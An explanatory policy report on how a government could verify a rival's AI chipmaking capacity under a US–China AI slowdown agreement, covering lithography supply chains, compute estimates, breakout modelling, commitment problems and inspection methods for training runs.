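# Verifying a Rival's Chip Industry During an AI Slowdown Agreement

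## What a slowdown agreement would limit, and how AI chips are made

Under a slowdown agreement, states would limit how fast or how far they and their companies make AI systems more capable. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Any serious one would have to include the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. It would most naturally limit training runs, the computations that produce AI models. A large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so it is hard to conduct in secret.

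Both countries could keep to the agreement's limits on training and still build chip factories, buy or develop chipmaking machines, and teach engineers to run them. None of this would produce a more capable AI model while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement ended, or one side walked out, a country that had spent those years building could make far more AI chips than on the day it signed. A government weighing such an agreement would therefore want to know what was happening inside its rival's chip industry as well as its data centers, but it might not be able to find out.

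### Limits on training and on clusters

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary, which gives a detailed example of what an agreement might restrict. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards AI much smarter than humans as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead only if the developer submits its code and data beforehand and on-site American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

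These numbers are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research on such algorithms.

A second rule would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A developer who stayed outside the monitored sites could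 therefore cross the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical.

The draft agreement would let chip production continue, with inspectors tracking it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips and the supply chain in place makes breakout faster, where breakout means leaving or breaking the agreement and quickly turning existing capacity into a forbidden capability. They write that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled both the chips and the supply chain.

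### From design to server

An AI chip starts as a design, and American companies lead in chip design by a wide margin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. China's leading designer is Huawei. Its strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller Chinese firms also design AI chips.

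Most designers send their designs to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, while Huawei relies on SMIC, a state-backed Chinese company. Inside the fab, machines deposit a thin layer of material on the wafer, a lithography machine prints a circuit pattern on it with light, and other machines etch the pattern into the layer. This cycle repeats many times, and a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. "7 nm" is the name of a node, or generation of chipmaking process. Nodes with smaller numbers produce denser and more efficient chips.

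China depends on foreign suppliers most for lithography. The two kinds of lithography machine that matter are EUV and immersion DUV. EUV machines, which are newer and print finer patterns, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which they generate by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and sharpen the image by passing the light through a layer of water. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML accounts for all EUV sales and 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

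SMIC gets around this by multi-patterning: it prints the most critical layers in two, three or four exposures with a DUV machine where TSMC would use one exposure with EUV. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made this way by 2022, but the method is slow and wasteful. Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many machine-hours on each wafer as TSMC does, and that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. A fab cuts each wafer into rectangles of silicon called dies, and yield is the share of dies that work.

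China began making its own immersion DUV machines in the summer of 2026, when a state-backed company in Shanghai started production, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 after that. By comparison, China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank. Brown told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that China would not have enough domestic machines suitable for making AI chips until some way into the 2030s. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed the reports of trial production of a Chinese EUV machine in 2025.

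American and Japanese companies are the dominant makers of etching tools, deposition tools and the instruments that check each layer, according to *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage*, an older brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Brown expects China to replace these tools well before it replaces ASML's.

A finished logic die does the arithmetic but holds little data, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started to produce HBM3, a generation that the South Koreans began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Memory is Huawei's main constraint in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will go into about 240,000 of the 1.5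 million AI chips that Huawei produces this year. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

Advanced packaging then joins logic dies and HBM into one chip. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which provides the short connections that fast memory needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC leads in this step too, and it plans packages in 2028 with more than twice the area of this year's. Huawei has promised that the 2028 successor to its Ascend 950 will have four times the performance per chip. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement would have to come from packaging, with larger dies and more of them in each package. Each failed package would then waste more silicon than before.

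The last step is to install the chips in servers and data centers. Nvidia sells a rack that links 72 chips. Huawei's chips are weaker, and it partly compensates by linking 384 of them across 16 racks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

### Stock, output, capacity and progress

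"How strong is the rival's chip industry?" is really four questions, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

A country's stock is the computing power of the chips it already owns or can reach. It determines what the country could train in the first weeks after a breakout. Analysts usually count stock in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The unit is convenient but crude, since it ignores memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 15 percent of an H100, though it is arguably better at running finished models.

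Output is the number of chips the industry makes in a month or a year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that estimate, Huawei's output in H100-equivalents is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which found that Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States.

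Capacity to expand is how much the industry could make if the state turned its plants to AI chips and finished the ones under construction. It can differ greatly from current output. Fabs measure capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers they begin to process each month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers (7 nm or better) a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each chip uses two. If Huawei had 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month and 20 percent of the dies worked, it would have enough logic dies for 280,000 chips a month, or 3.4 million a year. At a 50 percent yield, it would have enough for 8.4 million a year. Both figures are well above the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make, because there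 isn't enough memory for more. An observer who saw only the output of 2026 would therefore underestimate what SMIC's fabs could deliver once China solved its memory shortage.

Chip output can also overstate a country's domestic manufacturing capacity. Huawei produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. A teardown, in which engineers open a finished chip to learn who made it and how, found TSMC logic dies and South Korean HBM inside the company's leading model. Much of that year's production drew on a stockpile of such parts, so the total was weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do on their own.

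Technical progress is the hardest of the four to measure. Transistor density measures part of it. SMIC's best process in mass production packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. The five Shanghai lithography machines are also progress, although they add almost nothing to output this year. Much of it is what engineers have learned about raising yields, which no one can photograph or count. Progress matters most over long periods, because it determines how fast capacity can grow and how much computing power each wafer provides.

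### The computing gap in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said that China had about one million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips at home, and that Chinese companies could use almost another million remotely, mostly in data centers in Southeast Asia. Zakaria put the US total at more than 30 million. That is an American lead of about 30 to 1, or about 15 to 1 if the remote chips count as China's. Zakaria cautioned that "everyone's numbers are hazy."

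One source of haze is what to include. The October figures leave out foreign chips that are physically in China, and there are many of these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count that Zakaria made in April 2026, arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
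|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Adding the 900,000 or so imported chips to the October figures brings the American lead down to about 10 to 1.

The rows differ greatly in quality. Legal purchases appear in the sellers' financial filings. Smuggling is recorded only when someone notices it, and a single criminal case, over a plot to divert $2.6 billion in Nvidia chips, raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Remote use is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity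 serves Chinese customers.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, provides a rough cross-check. It estimated how much computing power China's developers would need to train and run their models, and also came to about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but Corvino concedes that estimating demand involves even more guesswork, and the two estimates could agree by luck.

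Other counts give different ratios. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* indicate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers and covers AI risk, puts the American lead at 16 to 1 for computing power in use and about 50 to 1 for production. The gap is much smaller for computing power in use because so much of what China uses is American technology that it has bought, smuggled or rented. The rented part may already be shrinking, because Washington tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026.

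All of these estimates put the United States far ahead, but they differ on whether the factor is 7 or 30, even though stock and output are the two quantities analysts have tried hardest to measure. The estimates also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months.

### Where US–China talks stand

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. A follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, participants told the *Los Angeles Times* for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being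 a trap." The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two sides agreed to hold regular discussions, which the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't restrict anyone's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification.

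Even the channel needs work before it can function. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

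A further meeting in Shenzhen in November produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding had no bearing on the two countries' competition in AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington now lets them buy, as they try to build their own chip industry.

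## How chip-industry growth during a slowdown shifts the balance of power

A fab that opens during a slowdown agreement doesn't break any limit on training, but it adds to the chips its owner could use after a breakout. It also makes the owner less dependent on chips that another country can withhold, as Nick Brown explained to ChinaTalk. Washington could at any moment cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. It can stop chip sales to China, but it has no control over chips already sold. It has very little leverage over chips that China makes with its own supply chain.

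That leverage could help hold an agreement together, because cutting off chips is a much milder penalty than an attack or a return to racing. Each fab that China can build and run without foreign help weakens the threat of a cutoff. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) judges that China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything AI needs on its own, from raw materials to finished devices. American strength depends heavily on allied suppliers.

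### Stocks, flows and a worked example

A simple stock-and-flow model shows how the balance would move:

*stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired*

An agreement that freezes AI development limits what a country may do with its stock. It leaves every term in this equation alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that State A makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year throughout, while State B makes 1 million in the first year and then increases its output at a steady rate. A starts with 30 million H100-equivalents and B with 3 million. This ratio favors B, since ChinaTalk treats a tenfold American lead over China as a worst case and its median estimates put the lead at 15 to 1 or more. The agreement lasts five years, and B's output keeps growing at the same rate afterwards.

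| | B grows 40% a year | B grows 60% a year | B starts at 1.5 million, grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's annual output after five years | 5.4 million | 10.5 million | 8.1 million |
| B's stock when the agreement ends (A has 80 million) | 13.9 million | 18.8 million | 19.4 million |
| Further years until B matches A's stock | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| The same, if chips last only five years | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

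The first two columns differ only in the growth rate. An analyst in State A who expected 40 percent growth when the true rate was 60 percent would underestimate B's output after five years by almost half, and would expect B to take seven years to catch up instead of four. The third column shows an error of the same relative size in the starting level, which is 1.5 million instead of the expected 1 million. With that error, the analyst would underestimate output by a third and overestimate the time to catch up by a year and a half.

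An error in the starting level stays the same size in proportion, while an error in the growth rate compounds. For about the first three years, the error in the starting level matters more. After ten years, it would still be a factor of 1.5, but the error from the growth rate would have reached a factor of 3.8. Misjudging the initial stock hardly matters. If B had secretly owned 6 million H100-equivalents at the start instead of 3 million, at 40 percent growth it would match A only about three weeks sooner.

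The catch-up times depend heavily on B's growth continuing after the agreement ends. If B's output stopped rising at 5.4 million chips a year, B would never catch up. If it stopped at 10.5 million, B would be making slightly more than A, but would need 126 years to close the gap of 61 million if no chips were retired. A therefore needs to know both how many chips B makes now and whether B can keep expanding, which depends on B's toolmakers and engineers.

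Chip retirement helps the state whose industry grows faster. If chips last five years, all of A's original 30 million will have been retired by the time the agreement ends. A will then have only the 50 million it made during the agreement, so B will have fewer to match.

Matching is only a convenient marker. Brown objects to treating the contest as win or lose, because nothing special happens when one country makes one more chip than the other. A rival with half of A's computing power might already be able to train a dangerous model.

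Growth of 40 to 60 percent is in the range analysts expect for China. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow by about a third each year. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Neither figure measures computing power directly. The assumption that State A's output stays flat is much less realistic, since Nvidia alone will make 23 million H100-equivalents this year and its output is rising quickly.

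### Projections for China's output

The most detailed public attempt to quantify this is a September 2026 report from Brown's think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which Brown wrote with Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department. They assumed that China would learn to make its own etching and deposition tools, and asked how many AI chips its lithography machines could then print. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives some support to that assumption, describing Chinese toolmakers as strong in etching and deposition but stuck in lithography.

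Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 immersion DUV machines between 2012 and early 2026. Ten more years at the recent rate of about 90 a year would bring the total above 1,200. China could then approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, though Brown told ChinaTalk that this would also require American production to taper off, Chinese production to accelerate, and Beijing to give AI chips priority.

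If imports stopped, the machines already in China would limit how many AI chips it could make. Brown says that even if all of them worked full time on AI chips, China would make roughly a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. Khan's interview with ChinaTalk includes a lower projection from the same report, in which China could be making about one hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s if tool exports stopped now. A tenth is the most the machines could physically produce, and a hundredth is presumably closer to what would happen in practice, since most machines would still be making other chips.

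Both ratios depend on American growth as well as on Chinese limits. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机* reports Brown and Khan's estimate that one machine of the most common type, in a fab with enough other equipment, could support more than 100,000 chips a year of the Ascend 910C class. China has imported about 270 such machines, which with enough other equipment could support at least 27 million chips a year, or 18 times Huawei's expected output in 2026. DeepSeek's researchers measured the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance, so those chips would equal about 16 million H100s, or 70 percent of what Nvidia will make this year. That share would fall to a tenth only if American output multiplied in the meantime, and an agreement that reduced the demand for AI chips could prevent that growth.

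The import figures are also open to question. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* notes that the totals are plausible but that nobody can reconstruct them from ASML's published accounts. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that the surge in buying may be ending. But ASML has said that the 2024 figure was unusually high partly because it was clearing a backlog, and the share covers all of ASML's machines. Brown and Khan put China's share of immersion DUV shipments alone at 60 to 70 percent up to early 2026.

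### Could China build its own machines sooner?

Brown does not expect enough suitable Chinese machines until some way into the 2030s, but several analysts expect faster progress. UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. If the Shanghai factory made 20 machines in 2027, as planned, and then doubled its output each year, it would replace the whole flow of imports by about 2029, provided the machines were as good as ASML's.

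China's own lithography machines probably won't be good enough to replace ASML's soon. HotHardware reports that the first ones trail ASML's in performance and reliability and need critical components from abroad, mostly from Japan. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) bases its estimate on ASML's history, matching the best Chinese prototype of 2025 to an ASML machine of about 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm production, and TSMC took three more to start making 7 nm chips in volume. At the same pace, China would reach that point between 2033 and 2036. A second method, which compares the ages of the two industries, gives a range of 2032 to 2038.

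Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the machines China builds or the AI chips it prints with them. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, fourteen years before TSMC used the technology for 7 nm chips. UBS could therefore be right that China will soon build immersion machines in quantity, and the AI Futures Project could also be right that those machines won't print many AI chips until the mid-2030s. The date when they print many AI chips matters more for the balance of computing power.

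History may also be a poor guide. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's experiments failed and can skip them. They can take apart the ASML machines they already own, and they have hired former ASML staff. Chinese fabs have had little reason to help by testing domestic machines, because ASML's give better yields, but a halt to imports would give them one. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, thinks China will not have advanced immersion machines by 2030, but argues that withdrawing ASML's maintenance crews would speed up China's progress. Chinese toolmakers could then service ASML's machines themselves and collect operating data that ASML now keeps from them. If so, the projection of a hundredfold gap is too confident, because it assumes a cutoff without accounting for the domestic progress that the cutoff would accelerate.

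A five-year slowdown agreement starting in 2027 would end in 2032, after the date by which UBS expects Chinese machines in volume and at the start of the AI Futures Project's range. An American government would sign without knowing which forecast was right, and would find out around the time the agreement expired.

### The commitment problem

State B could try to reassure A by promising not to exploit its new factories, but political scientists have explained in detail why such promises may fail. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would almost always leave both sides better off. One answer is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because no authority can enforce promises between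 states. A state that expects to weaken therefore cannot rely on what a stronger rival says it will do later.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability 0.9, and the winner keeps everything in both periods. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A.

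If A waits, B's growth will cut A's chance of winning to 0.5. B could then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war and will not settle for less, so A can get at most 0.6 in the second period. Even if B hands over everything in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to A, so A does better to fight now.

An early war is also bad for B, which can expect only 0.1 from it. B would gladly promise to take only 0.2 in the second period. A would then get 1.8 and B 0.2, which is better for both than fighting. But A knows in advance that B can get 0.4 once it is strong.

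The point at which A prefers to fight depends on the cost of fighting. With the costs above, A prefers to fight once it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.6. For a slowdown agreement, the equivalent of fighting could be refusing to sign, or leaving early and starting large training runs. Either would cost far less than a war, so a much smaller shift in power could break the agreement. If the cost were 0.02 for each side, and the probabilities described who would win a resumed race, A would leave once it expected its chance to fall below 0.76.

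*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that a state will attack pre-emptively before a rival develops such AI.

Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates in several situations that scholars had treated separately, including preventive war against a rising rival, pre-emptive attack where striking first brings an advantage, and bargaining over things that affect later bargaining power. Powell's example of the last is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Fabs are similar because two governments can bargain over them, and whoever keeps them is stronger in the next round. A limit on fabs would therefore not remove the commitment problem. If B stopped building, it would have to trust A not to exploit a lead that had become permanent,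 and China has reason to refuse that.

### Uncertainty about the shift

In the example, both states know how much stronger B will become. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examined what happens when they don't. They noted that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than from ordinary economic growth. If a rival could see the investment clearly, it could deter it by threatening to attack, and peace would hold. If the investment is hard to see, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, even if the state has been building nothing, as in their main case, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

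This makes verification more valuable than it would be if commitment were the only problem. If A could see B's fabs and toolmakers clearly, it could threaten to leave the agreement while it was still well ahead, which would give B a reason to build more slowly. Without that knowledge, A risks leaving too early or too late.

The two growth rates in the worked example show how long the uncertainty could last. One year in, B makes 1.4 million H100-equivalents on the slower path and 1.6 million on the faster one. If A's estimate for any given year could be 30 percent too high or too low, the ranges of estimates for the two paths would overlap until well into the fifth year. A series of estimates would help, because an error of the same percentage every year would not affect the estimated growth rate. But changes in smuggling or stockpiles would make the error vary from year to year.

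B may also prefer that A not know how fast B's chip industry is growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, so that Washington cannot predict its progress and has no reason for a clash before Chinese capabilities mature. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this concealment is risky, because an American government that could not rule out 60 percent growth might act as though that growth were certain, even if the true rate was 20 percent.

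### Reasons to worry less

A realistic agreement, lasting two or three years, would probably end before growth in China's chip industry had shifted the balance of power very far. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China will make that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. After 2028, memory will become less of a constraint, but Huawei's weaker chips will increasingly hold it back.

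American industry would be growing as well. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire considered a case in which Huawei's production rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing output still fell from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia was making more and better chips. In the worked example, if A's output grew by 40 percent a year and B's by 60 percent, A would still make five times as much as B after five years, and B would need 17 years to match A's annual output.

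These replies are strong as long as American growth continues, but both forecasts describe a world without an agreement. Nvidia expands because its customers expect to profit from more capable AI, and a ban on large training runs would reduce their demand for chips. Customers would still need chips to run existing models, but nobody knows how much of the growth that could support. Chinese expansion depends less on profit. The AI Futures Project notes that the state treats domestic lithography as a national mission, and that the third phase of its main chip investment fund has $48 billion to deploy. An agreement might therefore slow the American industry more than the Chinese one.

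Parallel growth would make the balance safer for A, but it would also let either side break out much faster. With its output rising by 40 percent a year, A would be making 54 million H100-equivalents a year when the agreement ended, instead of 10 million.

The last reply is that a safer transition to advanced AI may be worth a smaller lead. In the two-period example, the danger of a resumed race would add to the cost of leaving for both states. If it raised each state's cost from 0.1 to 0.2, A would stay in the agreement unless it expected its chance to fall below 0.4, rather than 0.6. The threshold would fall that far only if both states believed in the danger. If only A did, the threshold would be 0.5, because B would still be willing to risk a race and could use that willingness to demand more.

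## Why a training run is easier to verify than an industry

In the worked example, State A's forecast depended on how fast State B's chip output was growing. Most inspection methods that researchers have designed for an AI agreement would not measure that growth, because they are meant to check what existing chips compute. Even that is difficult, and some of the methods don't work yet. But a training run has several features that help an inspector, most of which a chip industry lacks.

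### How inspectors would check a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI computing was what the country said it was, and they have to rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centers. A country needs only one gap to cheat, so a set of checks is roughly as strong as the weakest of them.

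The first step is to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Few companies can make AI chips, whereas a developer could split a training run among many small sites. Each country would declare the chips it already had, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to show that none left the building. This could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the sites.

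Inspectors would then compare their count with chipmakers' production and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could also trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

The last step is to check what the chips are doing. Under a method called compute accounting, the operator of a data center declares every job it runs. Inspectors test those declarations against physical evidence, then ask whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. The evidence could come from several places:

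- **Power.** Sensors record how much electricity the chips draw. If they are doing undeclared work, they will use more power than the declared jobs need, or the declared jobs will seem oddly slow.
- **Network traffic.** Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips running a finished model exchange much less. Inspectors could sample this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints.
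- **The work itself.** Inspectors could rerun random segments of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. They would need further tests to catch forged records of training that never took place.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart prefer to do this by dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but they would be too slow for the updates that training needs. Inspectors would have to examine the cables, but they would not need to see the code.

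Compute accounting has to be very accurate if the limit on training is low. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, a data center with 10,000 of them performs about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, or 26 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. If inspectors accounted for 95 percent of its chip time, the other 5 percent would still be enough for a forbidden run every month. They would need to account for more than 96 percent to rule out such a run, and for an even larger share to rule out one spread over a longer period.

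### What is still unproven

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not verify rules on data-center computing if an agreement took effect today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many sites at little cost.

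Baker and colleagues reach a similar view. They outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but expect that states could get around checks built into or attached to chips until much more research is done. Security features inside chips have a poor record, and researchers with small budgets have broken those of leading companies. Power monitoring is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no published study measures how often this monitoring would mistake other work for training.

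*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments needn't wait for any of this. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of computer use. The inspectors could also question employees and walk through the data centers. This would expose trade secrets, but the commentary argues that both governments can already steal them. Inspectors with that much access could probably catch a forbidden run at a company they were watching, but they would still depend on chip counts to find a project elsewhere.

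Hidden clusters are the most serious gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The evidence is one image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state deliberately hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

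How much this matters depends on the limit. They list four proposals for agreements, whose ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the same assumed speed, a hidden cluster would reach those ceilings in the following times:

| Ceiling on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
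| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Satellites could find most clusters that posed a threat under the highest ceiling, but inspectors would need a nearly complete count of chips under the lowest.

A limit on training gives inspectors a well-defined job. The limit is a number, so governments that agreed on the facts would also agree on whether someone had broken it. A training run has a start and an end, and a frontier run occupies thousands of specialized chips for months. Few sites can hold that many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

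### The same tests applied to the chip industry

Baker and colleagues would account for chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space. Both objections apply to the chip industry. Its machines make chips for almost everything, and much of its progress consists of knowledge.

There is no obvious number at which a growing chip industry becomes a threat. Governments could cap wafer starts, but a country could still produce more working chips by improving its yield. A cap on finished AI chips would limit output more directly, but a country could stay under it while preparing to exceed it.

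There is also no single event for verifiers to detect. Thousands of firms supply the materials, lenses, pumps, software and machines that chipmaking needs, and constantly improve these products. A Chinese lithography machine might become good enough to make AI chips through hundreds of small changes, none of which would look important alone.

The same fabs also serve civilian customers. A line that prints phone processors can print AI dies if its owner installs different masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Fabs with older processes make chips for cars and appliances. A state could therefore have good commercial reasons for every fab it built, and an inspector who found a fab running at full capacity would still not know what it might make after a breakout.

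Progress inside a fab is even harder to see. Engineers may raise its yield by adjusting temperatures, gas flows and cleaning schedules, and the only evidence is in production records and what the staff know.

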